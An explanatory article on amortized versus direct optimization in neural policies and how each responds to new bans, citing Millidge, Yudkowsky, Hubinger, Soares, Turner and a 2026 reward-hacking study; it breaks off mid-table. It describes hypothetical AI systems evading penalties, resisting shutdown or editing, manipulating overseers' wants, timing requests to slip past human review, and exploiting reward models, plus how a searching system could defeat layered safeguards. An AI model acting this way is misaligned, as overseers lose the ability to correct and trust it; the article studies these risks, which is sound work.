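# Amortized versus direct optimization in trained neural policies

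## What amortized and direct optimization are

Amortized optimization and direct optimization are two ways for a system to find a good action. In amortized optimization, most of the computation happens in advance, during training, which produces a function that can then give an answer straight away. A system using direct optimization instead generates options when it faces a decision, compares them and takes the best. The distinction comes from Bayesian statistics. *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* (Beren Millidge, 2022) brought it into AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend. Researchers in that field disagree about which of the two a trained neural network is doing when it acts.

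The distinction between amortized and direct optimization matters in practice in large part because people forbid AI systems to do particular things, and training cannot cover every ban that someone will later impose. A system that searches through its options can find another way to the same result the first time it encounters a new ban. A system that only reuses learned responses may stall, comply or keep repeating the blocked action, depending on what it learned.

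### The basic terms

A *policy* is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. Here the rule is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers. A *forward pass* is one run of the network from input to output. It goes through a fixed number of layers, so a hard question gets no more computation than an easy one within a single pass. An *objective* is the quantity used to judge which options are better, such as the length of a route or the score in a game. When lower is better, machine-learning researchers usually call it a loss or a cost.

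*Search* means generating several candidate actions or plans, evaluating them and choosing among them. A chess program that tries out thousands of continuations before each move is searching. A *heuristic* is a learned response that usually works in situations like those in training, such as a club player's habit of castling early.

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a storeroom to an office. It can take the north corridor (40 metres), the courtyard (55 metres) or the basement (90 metres). One day a sign bars robots from the north corridor, and no sign of this kind appeared in training. If the robot uses direct optimization and can read the sign, it rules out the corridor, compares the two remaining routes and takes the courtyard because it is shorter. If it uses amortized optimization, its network has learned to turn north when it has a parcel for the office. The network receives the sign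 only as part of the camera image, so the robot may still turn north. It may stop if signs in training usually went with stopping, or cross the courtyard if training included enough closures of other kinds for the network to generalize from them.

### From Bayesian statistics to a general method

In Bayesian statistics, the usual task is to infer hidden quantities from observed data. For example, one might infer the slant of the handwriting and the thickness of the pen from an image of a handwritten digit. The answer is a *posterior*, a probability distribution over the hidden quantities given the image. Exact posteriors are mostly too hard to compute, so variational inference searches a family of simple distributions, such as bell curves, for the one closest to the posterior. Inference then becomes a separate optimization problem for each image.

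The classical methods solved these problems one at a time, starting from a guess and improving it step by step. Millidge's thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), calls this iterative inference and dates the alternative's rise to 2013, when Kingma and Welling introduced the variational autoencoder. This model's encoder network takes an image and outputs the parameters of the approximate posterior in one pass. Learning to produce good answers takes computation during training, but each new image then requires little.

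Rui Shu (2017), in a blog post called *amortized optimization*, generalized the idea beyond statistics and gave it that name, which he says he made up. Given a family of optimization problems, one for each context, we can solve a sample of them and train a learner on the results to predict solutions for new contexts. Shu adds that this requires a recoverable pattern connecting contexts with solutions. Prediction is unlikely to work well where the loss changes abruptly with the context. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, built a formal definition on Shu's and showed that researchers in reinforcement learning, sparse coding and several other areas had been using the same method under different names.

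### The two formulas

Millidge writes direct optimization, for the case of variational inference, as

$$\theta^*_{\text{direct}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(\theta; x)\ \|\ p(x, \theta)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the current data point, and $\theta$ is the answer sought for it, in this setting the parameters of the posterior. The approximate distribution for this $x$ is $q(\theta; x)$, and $p(x, \theta)$ is the joint probability that the statistical model gives to the data and the hidden quantity. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another by averaging $\log q$ minus $\log p$ over draws from $q$. The notation $\arg\min_\theta$ means the value of $\theta$ that minimizes the expression after it. Nothing in the formula carries over from one $x$ to the next, so each new data point requires a new minimization.

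The amortized counterpart is

$$\theta^*_{\text{amortized}} = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{p(D)}\big[\,\mathcal{L}(\theta^*, f_\phi(x))\,\big]$$

The dataset $D = \{(x_1, \theta^*_1), (x_2, \theta^*_2), \dots\}$ pairs each situation $x$ with a good answer $\theta^*$. The function $f_\phi$ is in practice a neural network with parameters $\phi$, and $f_\phi(x)$ is its answer for $x$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ penalizes the gap between $f_\phi(x)$ and the recorded answer $\theta^*$, and $\mathbb{E}_{p(D)}$ averages this penalty over the dataset. Training minimizes the average over $\phi$ for all situations together, so at run time the policy only has to evaluate $f_\phi(x)$.

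Readers stumbled over this notation, and partly with good reason. The first version of the post had $\arg\max$ in both formulas, which would make the loss as large as possible; the revision, Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, which Millidge wrote as part of his work at the AI company Conjecture, corrects this to $\arg\min$. One reader then asked why the first formula compares a distribution over $\theta$ with a joint distribution over $x$ and $\theta$, where one would expect the posterior $p(\theta \mid x)$. This turns out to be harmless. Because $p(x, \theta) = p(\theta \mid x)\,p(x)$,

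$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q\ \|\ p(x,\theta)\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big[q\ \|\ p(\theta \mid x)\big] - \log p(x)$$

and the last term is the same for every candidate $q$. Both versions have the same minimum. Statisticians work with the joint probability because they can compute it, whereas the posterior is exactly what they lack, and Shu's derivation has the joint in the same place.

The reader's other complaints stand. In the first formula $\theta$ does two jobs, as the hidden quantity and as the parameters of a distribution over it. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, had kept the two apart. In the second formula the left-hand side bears the label $\theta$ although the minimization returns a $\phi$. And planning, Millidge's own main example of direct optimization, involves no posterior at all. A version close to Amos's avoids these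 troubles. Let $c(y; x)$ be the cost of action $y$ in situation $x$, and $Y$ the set of available actions:

$$\text{direct:}\quad y^*(x) = \arg\min_{y \in Y}\ c(y; x)$$

$$\text{amortized:}\quad \hat{y}(x) = f_{\hat\phi}(x), \quad \text{where}\quad \hat\phi = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,c(f_\phi(x); x)\,\big]$$

A ban shrinks the set of permitted actions from $Y$ to a smaller set $C$. A direct optimizer then minimizes over $C$ instead of $Y$, and the rest of its procedure is unchanged. An amortized policy does not minimize over actions when it runs, so the ban can only enter as part of the network's input $x$. If no such input occurred in training, $\hat\phi$ was chosen without taking the ban into account.

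Amos calls a model *fully amortized* if it never uses the cost function after training, and finds it remarkable how often such models still predict good solutions. *Semi-amortized* models, which fall between full amortization and direct optimization, do use the cost function, typically to improve an answer over several steps. Training methods also vary. A network can learn to imitate known solutions, as in Millidge's second formula. In control problems, where the solutions are an expert's actions, researchers call this behavioural cloning. A network can also learn from the cost of its own answers, without being given solutions, as in the last formula above.

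### What the word "amortized" refers to

Amortized optimization spreads the computation used to train a network over the decisions the network later makes, as an accountant spreads the price of a machine over its years of use. Suppose training takes 1,000,000 units of computation, each answer from the trained network takes 1 unit, and finding an answer by search takes 1,001. After $n$ decisions, the amortized system has used $1{,}000{,}000 + n$ units and the direct one $1{,}001\,n$. Each decision by the network takes 1,000 fewer units than search, so the totals are equal after 1,000 decisions. After a million decisions, the amortized system has used an average of 2 units per decision, including training, compared with 1,001 for search.

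Real speed-ups can be larger. Amos timed the encoder of a variational autoencoder trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The encoder solved a batch of 1,024 inference problems in 0.4 milliseconds, but solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. Amos reports a speed-up of 25,000 times (the rounded timings give 20,000). Training the autoencoder involves solving these problems at every step, so the speed-up can shorten the whole run from a month to a few hours.

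Amortized answers tend to be somewhat less accurate than fully optimized ones. In *Iterative Amortized Inference*, Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018) call this loss of accuracy the *amortization gap*. They propose to narrow it with models that learn to refine their estimates repeatedly, instead of mapping data directly to an answer. The break-even calculation also assumes that the million units of training covered the kinds of problems that later come up. A ban unlike anything in training breaks that assumption. The network still uses 1 unit to answer, but it was trained on other problems.

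### Model-free and model-based reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, had a similar division long before the term "amortized optimization" was in use. Its methods are divided by whether they use a *transition model*, a representation of what each action leads to. Model-free methods work without one, learning a policy, or a value function that estimates how much reward will follow from a given state or action, and then acting on what they have learned. Model-based methods typically use a transition model to plan, working out the consequences of possible actions and selecting a good sequence. Many of them carry out only the first action, observe the result and plan again, which engineers call model-predictive control.

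Millidge equates model-free methods with amortized optimization and model-based planning with direct optimization. In his thesis, he had written that the two distinctions match "rather cleanly (although not perfectly)". The mismatch is clearest in the earlier paper by Millidge and colleagues, which classifies algorithms by whether they optimize single actions or whole plans and, separately, by whether they do so in advance or at decision time.

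| | Amortized | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Policies (one action at a time) | Standard model-free learning, such as policy gradients | Some methods from control theory that fit a policy to each state as it arises |
| Plans (a sequence of actions) | Almost unexplored in 2020 | Standard model-based planning |

The usual equation covers two of the four cells. One of the others, which the paper describes as nearly empty, is for networks that map a state directly to a whole sequence of actions. The paper compares these networks to the fixed action patterns that ethologists describe in animals. Such a system would produce plans without planning at run time, so a plan in the output does not prove that the system searched for it.

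Q-learning is harder to classify because it compares actions at run time. The network assigns a learned score to each available action, and the system takes the action with the highest score. Millidge and colleagues still count Q-learning with a learned score function as amortized. The scores come from training, and the system does not work out at run time what each action would lead to. If a new obstacle makes the top-scoring action useless, its score stays high unless the network has learned to respond to obstacles of that kind.

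A commenter on Conjecture's version described a clearer pair of examples from language models. Both use a reward model, a network trained to score a language model's answers. Rejection sampling has the language model write many answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score, which is direct optimization against the reward model. The second stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the same scores to train the language model until its first answer tends to score well, which is amortized optimization. The two methods have the same objective but differ in when the computation takes place.

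Many working systems combine the two. The Go program AlphaGo searches a tree of moves using learned networks, and *Control as Hybrid Inference* (2020) describes an agent that makes a quick learned guess and then refines it by planning. Millidge interprets the cognitive science of human choice as showing a similar mix, in which people act from habit in familiar tasks and can plan when a task is new and they have the energy.

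### What unlimited computation would do to each

The two approaches often produce the same behaviour in familiar situations, but according to Conjecture's version of the post, they would converge to different results with unlimited computation. A direct optimizer would find the optimal solution to the problem, while an amortized optimizer would find the best possible estimate of the solutions, given its data.

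Millidge illustrates the difference with chess. A program that uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that builds a tree of possible moves and evaluates its branches, needs only the rules and enough computing time to play arbitrarily well. An amortized player would have to see millions of games, from which it learns what good play in those games looks like. His other example is a language model asked for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves the alignment problem. The training text contains speculation about what a solution might be but no such textbook, so a better fit to the text yields better speculation. On this view, more computation improves the estimate but doesn't change what is being estimated.

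A direct optimizer's solution is optimal only by its own objective and transition model, so if the model is wrong about the world, the best plan inside the model may fail outside it. For an amortized optimizer, a commenter on the post pointed out that more computation can also produce more data. A reinforcement learner mostly uses extra computation to play more games or try more actions, so unlimited computation would give it an unlimited dataset, which could include every solution a direct optimizer would find, even the unwanted ones. That objection seems right. Millidge's claim holds for a fixed dataset, so it applies well to imitation of recorded solutions and much less well to learning by trial and error.

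The two kinds of system still differ in how they can depart from their past behaviour. A direct optimizer works out each answer anew, so given enough computing time it can do something wholly unlike anything it has done before. An amortized policy's behaviour in an unfamiliar situation depends on how its network generalizes, and Millidge expects it to stay near its earlier behaviour.

This expectation assumes that an amortized policy contains no search, which its training cannot guarantee. The best way to predict solutions to some problems may be to solve them, so training could produce a network that itself searches for outputs that score well on an objective it represents. Alignment researchers call such a model a *mesa-optimizer*. In 2022 Millidge thought powerful mesa-optimizers would have difficulty forming inside a single forward pass, which has a fixed length and no loops or branches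 for a search tree. He held this view loosely and thought larger networks or new designs might change the situation. One commenter replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer requires, and that the space of networks without loops is very large. The revised post also allows for an optimizer spread over several forward passes, since a language model reads its own earlier output as it writes.

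Banning a plan may not be enough when a system does search, because the system may then pick the most similar plan that is still permitted. Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, calls this plan the *nearest unblocked strategy*. If plan X scores best and a penalty rules it out, the next-best plan may be an X′ that differs from X just enough to escape the penalty.

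## The view that capable systems search, so a ban shifts them to the nearest permitted plan

Some alignment researchers expect capable AI systems to search for plans whether or not anyone designed them to. On this view, a ban removes one plan but not the reason for choosing it, so the system moves to the best plan that remains. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early alignment researcher, made this argument in an Arbital article on nearest unblocked strategies. He was criticising a natural way of fixing misbehaviour, in which designers watch a system and add a penalty whenever they see it do something bad.

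### The argument from penalties

Let $U_i$ be the system's utility function, the score it gives to plans, at round $i$ of the fixing. Let $\Pi_i$ be the set of plans it can come up with at that stage. The system picks

$$X_i = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_i}\ U_i(\pi)$$

If the designers dislike $X_i$, they write a penalty $P_i$ that covers it and subtract this from the score:

$$U_{i+1}(\pi) = U_i(\pi) - P_i(\pi)$$

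The best plan in $\Pi_i$ may now look acceptable, so the designers may conclude that the fix worked. When the system later becomes more capable, the set of plans grows to $\Pi_{i+1}$. Whatever made $X_i$ attractive is still part of $U_{i+1}$, so a new plan just outside what $P_i$ covers can score almost as well as $X_i$ did.

Arbital's illustration is a system that aims at human happiness, measured in brain states. At first it organizes files and tells jokes. With more computing power it finds that heroin would produce more happiness, so the programmers add a 100-point penalty for giving people heroin. It turns to cocaine. Once the programmers have penalized every drug they can list, it starts researching a drug that isn't on the list. When they penalize the AI for forcibly administering any psychoactive drug, it plans a separate machine to hand out heroin, then payments to humans who will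 do it, then an advertising campaign. After one more penalty it goes back to harmless chores. Eventually it becomes capable enough to resist further editing, and finds that it could alter human brains so that they make their own opiates.

The story is invented, and it assumes that after each new penalty there is always another bad plan close to the banned one. The short essay *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives a reason to expect this. The system was already attempting the banned behaviour, so that behaviour probably scored well, and similar behaviours are likely to score well too. This reasoning assumes that the objective gives similar plans similar scores. An optimizer ranks plans only by score, so otherwise its next choice would not resemble the banned plan.

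People sometimes behave this way too. When a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses often move to a similar one that is barely legal. Yudkowsky concedes that people obeying the law are a poor analogy for an algorithm, but he takes such cases as evidence that the pattern occurs in practice.

### An example with five plans

Suppose a company puts an AI system in charge of customer support and scores it by customers' ratings. The system compares five plans.

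| Plan | Score |
|---|---|
| Send a gift voucher for every five-star rating | 10 |
| Send a discount code for every five-star rating | 9.9 |
| Enter everyone who leaves five stars in a prize draw | 9.8 |
| Solve customers' problems faster | 7 |
| Apologize more often | 3 |

The designers want the system to solve problems faster, but it sends vouchers instead. When they ban vouchers, it switches to discount codes, and when they ban those, it sets up a prize draw. It adopts the plan they wanted only after they ban prize draws too. The system loses 0.1 points from each of the first two bans and 2.8 from the third.

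A mild penalty would do even less than a ban. If the designers subtract 2 points from all three bribes, the bribes still score 8, 7.9 and 7.8, and the vouchers continue. A penalty of more than 3 points on any reward for a rating would work in a single step. But to write that penalty, the designers must describe the whole class of bribes. A real system might have thousands of plans between 7 and 10, including some that nobody would recognize as bribes beforehand.

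The order of the scores matters as well. If solving problems faster had scored 9.95, the first ban would have been enough.

### When the argument applies

Yudkowsky gives three preconditions in the Arbital article:

- The system is a consequentialist, meaning that it chooses actions for their consequences, or it runs some other search that can arrive at a similar plan when a ban blocks the first.
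- The domain is rich, meaning that it is too complicated for the designers to be sure they have described every relevant neighbour of the banned plan.
- The designers cannot specify completely what they want. If they could, they would give the system that goal and would have nothing to patch.

Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition. If the designers ban the centre square, they can check the other eight. The centre lies on four winning lines, a corner on three and a side square on two, so no permitted square is an equal substitute. Chess allows far more plans, but it fails the third condition because its rules define checkmate exactly. A program that searches for checkmate already has the goal its designers want, so they don't need to ban any of its moves.

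Yudkowsky gives an example that complicates the third condition. In it, an early, weak chess program keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If its programmers forbid the move, it may well move the queen to the left edge for the same reason. The program has the correct goal but evaluates positions badly, so a bad plan can return in a new form even when the designers have specified the goal perfectly.

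*Strategy Masking* (2025) describes a ban that worked. Its agent played a small game whose rules define what counts as a lie, and the experimenters gave lying a negative weight in the values the agent used to choose its actions. Over 5,000 games, lies fell to nearly zero. The exact definition left no near-lie that the agent could use instead.

In richer settings, designers regularly overlook options. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects anecdotes in which optimization exploited bugs in a physics engine, blind spots in a learned simulator, scripted opponents in games, and even the people helping with an experiment. Striking cases can't establish how often this happens, but they make the second condition plausible for most practical work.

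The older case of Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat built to search for good designs, comes closest to Yudkowsky's argument. In the early 1980s it produced fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold back some tonnage as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships for this, so that damaged ships at the front could swap places with fresh ones at the rear. The tournament's directors changed the rules to slow the swap. According to a passage from Lenat that a reader posted under *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself to keep the fleet agile.

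Lenat wrote the search into Eurisko, but nobody writes one into a trained neural network, so whether such a network meets the first precondition is disputed. People who disagree about that can often agree on the second and third preconditions, which depend on the task and the designers. If a network does not compare plans when it acts, penalizing vouchers does not make discount codes its top-ranked plan.

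Training can meet the first precondition even when the finished network does not. Training is a search over the network's parameters, so a penalty added during training may push that search towards a neighbouring exploit. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) added penalties while training a language model to write counselling replies that a reward model would score highly. Every five steps, a second language model checked a sample of the replies for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour, such as opening with "Okay" or stacking several questions together, and could write a new penalty. It wrote 20 penalties over 200 steps.

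The results give mixed support to the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument. The patches helped: late in training, the penalized model scored 3.84 on a separate benchmark of counselling quality, against 3.39 for a model trained without penalties. The list of penalties tended to grow, but Baldo and colleagues attribute this to old habits that persisted at low rates, which is different from new habits replacing old ones. A follow-up supports the argument better. They retrained the reward model on about 15,000 extra comparisons that marked the known habits as bad, but a policy trained on the new reward model alone still learned to exploit it. The reward kept rising while the benchmark score rose and then fell. The second language model wrote mostly different penalties for the new reward model than it had before, though the experiment does not show that the new exploits were the nearest ones to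 the old.

### Why stacked restrictions may fail together

Designers who distrust a single ban can add others, so that harm occurs only if every one of them fails. Engineers call this defence in depth. Suppose an AI system must not send customer data outside a company, and a message filter, a firewall and a human reviewer each stand in the way. Each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

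$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or 0.1% of the time. If they always fail in the same cases, they fail together 10% of the time, and the second and third restrictions add nothing. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a starker version with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The joint figure is one in ten billion with independent failures and 10% with perfectly correlated ones.

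Even a partial overlap in the restrictions' failures removes most of the benefit of combining them. If the data takes a form that gets past all three restrictions in 5% of cases, and their other failures are independent, the joint failure rate is just over 5%, about fifty times what it would be if all their failures were independent.

A system that searches can find the overlap by looking for a single plan that gets past the filter, the firewall and the reviewer together. The 10% ceiling also depends on each restriction keeping its usual failure rate. If testers measured that rate on ordinary messages, a search for failing cases could push it well above 10%.

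It is unclear how much real safeguards overlap. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques theoretically and tentatively concluded that they share many failure modes, with notable differences between techniques. These are methods for training and designing AI systems, so the comparison is only indirectly relevant to bans that people impose on a finished system.

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* draws a stronger conclusion, that designers should build a system that does not run a harmful search rather than count on the search finding nothing, because it may consider strategies they never imagined. The article recommends keeping the restrictions as a fallback, like the containment shell of a nuclear reactor. Its example is a shutdown button on an AI that fetches coffee. The AI can't fetch coffee once someone has switched it off, and each attempt to patch this creates a new problem.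 If the designers reward it for having a button, its best plan is to keep the button and stop anyone from pressing it. If they reward it for letting people press the button when they want to, its best plan is to change what they want. If they make it shut down after a press, it can first build a second system to fetch the coffee. Arbital's *Patch resistance* names this kind of difficulty, which most simple fixes only recreate somewhere else.

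### Why training might produce search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, 2019) argued that training can produce a network that runs a search, even if nobody intended it. They coined the term "mesa-optimizer" for such a network and defined it by what happens inside the network, because behaviour alone can mislead. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so.

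Their first reason is the variety of situations that a policy must handle. Responses tuned in training have to cover every situation, whereas a search at run time deals only with the one at hand. In the paper's toy model, an environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, and each needs a completely different policy. Training has $P$ bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit is enough to halve a set of candidates. Producing a network that can apply $x$ bits of its own at run time costs $f(x)$, and training divides the rest among the $N$ situations. Each situation then receives

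$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits in total, and the model assumes that training selects the $x$ that makes this largest, with $f(x)$ no larger than $P$. For illustration, take $P = 1{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$.

| Kinds of situation ($N$) | Best $x$ (search at run time) | Bits from tuning | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 499.5 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 40 | 20 | 15 | 35 | 25 |
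| 100 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 10 |

Search adds almost nothing when there are two kinds of situation, but when there are 100, it is best to devote all of the training to producing a network that searches.

Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes many questionable assumptions. The most important is probably that every situation needs a completely different policy. Where situations have a lot in common, one tuned response can serve many of them, so $N$ is effectively much smaller. Amortized optimization works best under those conditions.

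Their second reason is that search is compact. Recording the way through a maze with 1,000 two-way junctions takes 1,000 bits, one for each turn, but a program that finds a path through any maze stays the same length however large the maze is. Training tends to favour simple functions, and if this tendency is strong enough, training might produce the path-finding program even from a single maze. If a ban then closed a corridor, a network with such a program could find another route, while a network that had only memorized the turns could not.

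Hubinger and colleagues also give several reasons why search might not appear. Developers in 2019 used far more computation to train most models than to run them, which favours a network of finely tuned heuristics. Gradient descent, the usual training method, improves a network in small steps, and a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it helps at all. Penalties on running time favour answers worked out in advance. The best programs for Go and chess did search, but their programmers had written the search by hand. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. Their argument gives good reason to think search would be useful to a network in a varied environment, but whether gradient descent finds it is an empirical question, which researchers have since studied in networks trained on games such as Sokoban.

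### General skill against a trained aversion

Designers can also try to train a system to avoid certain lines of thought. Nate Soares's *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) argues that general problem-solving skill can undo this kind of aversion. In his story, an AI designs experiments for a biology laboratory, and training has given it a mechanism that shuts down any thought about deceiving its operators. Long sets of instructions are delayed because humans are reviewing them, but the mechanism stops the AI from pursuing that explanation.

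One of the AI's ordinary habits for dealing with obstacles is to restate a difficult problem in a standard form and solve it there. It represents the laboratory as a graph, a network of points and weighted links, in which some of the numbers happen to represent how carefully each operator checks the AI's work. A brute-force search then finds that waiting for a particular weekday and sending a dozen small requests first will get the instructions past review. The aversion is not triggered, because training never applied it to graphs.

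Each of these habits is harmless and useful by itself. Designers can train away open thoughts of deception with little harm to the system, but training away the habit of looking at a problem in a new form would severely damage its abilities. Soares therefore expects a narrow aversion to weaken as general skill grows, even if it seemed to work well in earlier systems.

Soares calls the story fanciful and does not claim that real systems will reason this way. He argues that any system able to solve hard problems must organize its thinking somehow, and that a different set of flexible skills would have a different gap. Mark Xu, a researcher at the alignment organization ARC, asked why the nearest strategy that escapes the aversion would be an elaborate translation into graphs rather than something more mundane. Soares agreed that this was a fair question. The story describes one way an aversion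 could fail, but not how likely that is. It also assumes a system that already searches, so it is not evidence that trained networks do.

### Whether future systems will have the right architecture

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, raised the main objection in a comment on the Arbital article. He agreed that penalties would fail for a system that pursues an explicit, directly defined goal, but he took this as a reason not to build such systems. He also pointed out that a researcher who dismisses the problem may expect sophisticated AI to work differently. A network that never ranks plans by a goal it represents has no second-best plan to switch to when one is banned. Christiano also doubted that anyone would build a system to maximize something and rule out bad solutions with improvised penalties, because the approach "looks totally doomed".

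Yudkowsky replied that the real disagreement might be over whether the advanced systems that matter will take "the maximum of anything over a rich space", and he expected that they would. Christiano preferred an approval-directed agent, which takes whatever action its overseer would rate most highly. Yudkowsky was willing to bet that this agent would also turn out to maximize over a rich space once someone had worked out its architecture in more detail. He said he would edit the article to state that the problem depends on this kind of maximizing.

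The reply is right about an approval-directed agent that generates many actions, predicts the overseer's rating of each and takes the one rated highest. That agent is searching, and if its first choice is banned, it will take the action with the next-highest rating. But designers could also train a network on actions that overseers approved of and let it respond directly, without comparing options at run time. Yudkowsky expects capable systems to search, and the exchange contains no evidence about trained networks that would settle whether he is right.

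In 2026, Baldo and colleagues used a reward that subtracts half a point from a learned score for each listed bad habit. This is very close to the design Christiano thought nobody reasonable would try, so his expectation about what people would build has held up less well.

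## The view that trained networks repeat and generalize what training rewarded

Other alignment researchers start from the fact that reward changes a network's parameters, or weights, during training. On this view, the trained network keeps doing the kinds of things that earned reward and extends them to new situations in whatever way its weights allow, rather than comparing plans when it acts.

### What reward does to a network

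The best-known argument for this view is Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner objects to the assumption that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. He thinks most trained policies won't be reward optimizers, because reward only makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

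Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen responses such as grabbing an object that looks like rubbish. Later the robot learns that pressing the button changes it. Turner sees no reason for the robot to seize the button, since training never strengthened thoughts about buttons. A robot that had come to care about tidying would have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it could make the robot stop tidying.

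Turner disputes the argument that training should produce agents that pursue reward because it selects for high reward. He points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue genetic fitness. Similarly, if a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for approaching red things as for pursuing reward. These examples show that the selection argument is too weak to establish that training produces reward optimizers, but they don't rule them out. Turner allows that some people seem to value reward for its own sake.

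Another reply comes from reinforcement learning theory, where convergence theorems guarantee that some algorithms will eventually find the policy with the most reward. Turner points out that the theorems' conditions fail outside small problems. An agent that had to try every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so no real system explores that way.

### One update, step by step

The parcel robot can show what a single update does. Suppose it has only two routes, the north corridor and the courtyard. The network gives each route $k$ a score $z_k$, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

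$$\pi(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Both scores start at 0, so the robot takes each route half the time. It tries each once, earning 10 for the north corridor and 6 for the courtyard. Many current methods, including the one that Baldo and colleagues used, then compute an *advantage* $A_i$ for each try, which is its reward minus the average reward of the group. The average here is 8, so the advantages are $+2$ and $-2$. A policy-gradient update changes the scores by

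$$\Delta z_k = \alpha \sum_i A_i\,\big(\mathbf{1}[a_i = k] - \pi(k)\big)$$

where $a_i$ is the route taken on try $i$, the term $\mathbf{1}[a_i = k]$ equals 1 if that route was $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$,

$$\Delta z_{\text{north}} = 0.1\,\big[2\,(1 - 0.5) + (-2)(0 - 0.5)\big] = 0.2$$

and the courtyard's score falls by 0.2. The probability of going north rises from 50% to about 60%. In a real network the update changes the weights that produce the scores, but it pushes behaviour in the same direction.

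The rewards act only as multipliers in the update. Afterward, the robot has slightly different weights but doesn't store the 10 or the 6. Adding 100 to both rewards would not change the update, because the average would also rise by 100. This fits Turner's suggestion to think of reward as a schedule of reinforcement rather than a measure of how good an outcome is.

After thousands of such updates, the robot goes north almost every time. If training then stops and someone hangs up a sign barring robots, no update will adjust the robot's weights to the sign.

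Turner added a note in 2023 limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods like this one. He also said he had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. This is a large gap because his argument about the button depends on the robot having no thoughts about reward that training could strengthen, and a language model's pretraining data includes a great deal of text about reward.

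A second limit, which matters more for bans, is that Turner's argument covers what a network pursues but not whether it searches. A robot with no interest in reward could still care about a tidy room, compare ways of getting rubbish into the bin, and switch to another when someone blocks the usual one. The tidy robot in Turner's example, which foresees what the button would do to it, already seems to be comparing futures. The conclusion that a network only reuses learned responses needs a further premise about how the network produces its actions.

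### Context-triggered habits

Shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, is an account of what training produces. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes human values as influences on decisions that particular contexts activate. When someone sees a friend smile, for example, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. With repetition, these thoughts become a "friendship shard", which is active around friends and mostly inactive elsewhere. The Alignment Forum's page on *Shard Theory* extends the idea to artificial networks, defining a shard as any computation that a context activates and that steers behaviour. Reinforcement makes a shard more likely to activate again on similar inputs.

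A parcel robot built like this might have one shard that responds to parcels and another that responds to warning signs. What it does at the new sign would depend on whether the sign looks enough like the old ones to activate the warning shard, and on which shard then has more influence. Shards could also steer a planner, so knowing that the robot has shards isn't enough to tell whether it searches.

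In Conjecture's version of his post, Millidge wrote that amortized agents "repeat and generalize behaviours" that led to reward. He read shard theory as implicitly claiming that advanced AI will resemble today's model-free agents more than planners such as AlphaGo, and he thought this quite likely. Planning works very well in board games but poorly when there are a great many possible actions, when chance plays a part, or when the agent can't see everything relevant. Millidge also saw a weakness in policies that don't plan, because he doubted that current networks could generalize accurately very far from their training data.

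He also thought that developers could in theory use scaling laws, the regular relationships between a network's size, its data and its error, to characterize this behaviour before deployment. This seems unlikely to help with bans, because scaling laws describe average error over many inputs and so give little guidance about how one robot will respond to one unfamiliar sign.

Some of the best evidence for learned habits comes from language models trained against a reward model without penalties. When Baldo and colleagues trained one to write counselling replies, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Another model, trained to write stories, put the word "galactic" into nearly all of them, whatever the prompt asked for. A system that searched for the best story each time might do this too, if the reward model scored the word highly enough. But the habits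 also spread to the model's reasoning, which the reward model did not score. The share of traces in which the model named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%. That looks more like a strengthened habit than a choice, although naming the forum may have helped the model settle into a style that scored well.

### Four responses to a novel prohibition

If a policy only repeats and generalizes, it could respond to a new ban in four ways.

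| Response | Why the parcel robot would do it | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | The sign resembles signs that training linked with giving up a delivery | It turns round and takes the parcel back to the storeroom |
| Stalling | The sign weakens the habit of going north, and no other habit is strong enough to take over | It waits at the entrance, or edges forward and back |
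| Repeated attempts | The sign barely affects the network's scores | It drives past the sign or, if there is a locked door, keeps running into it |
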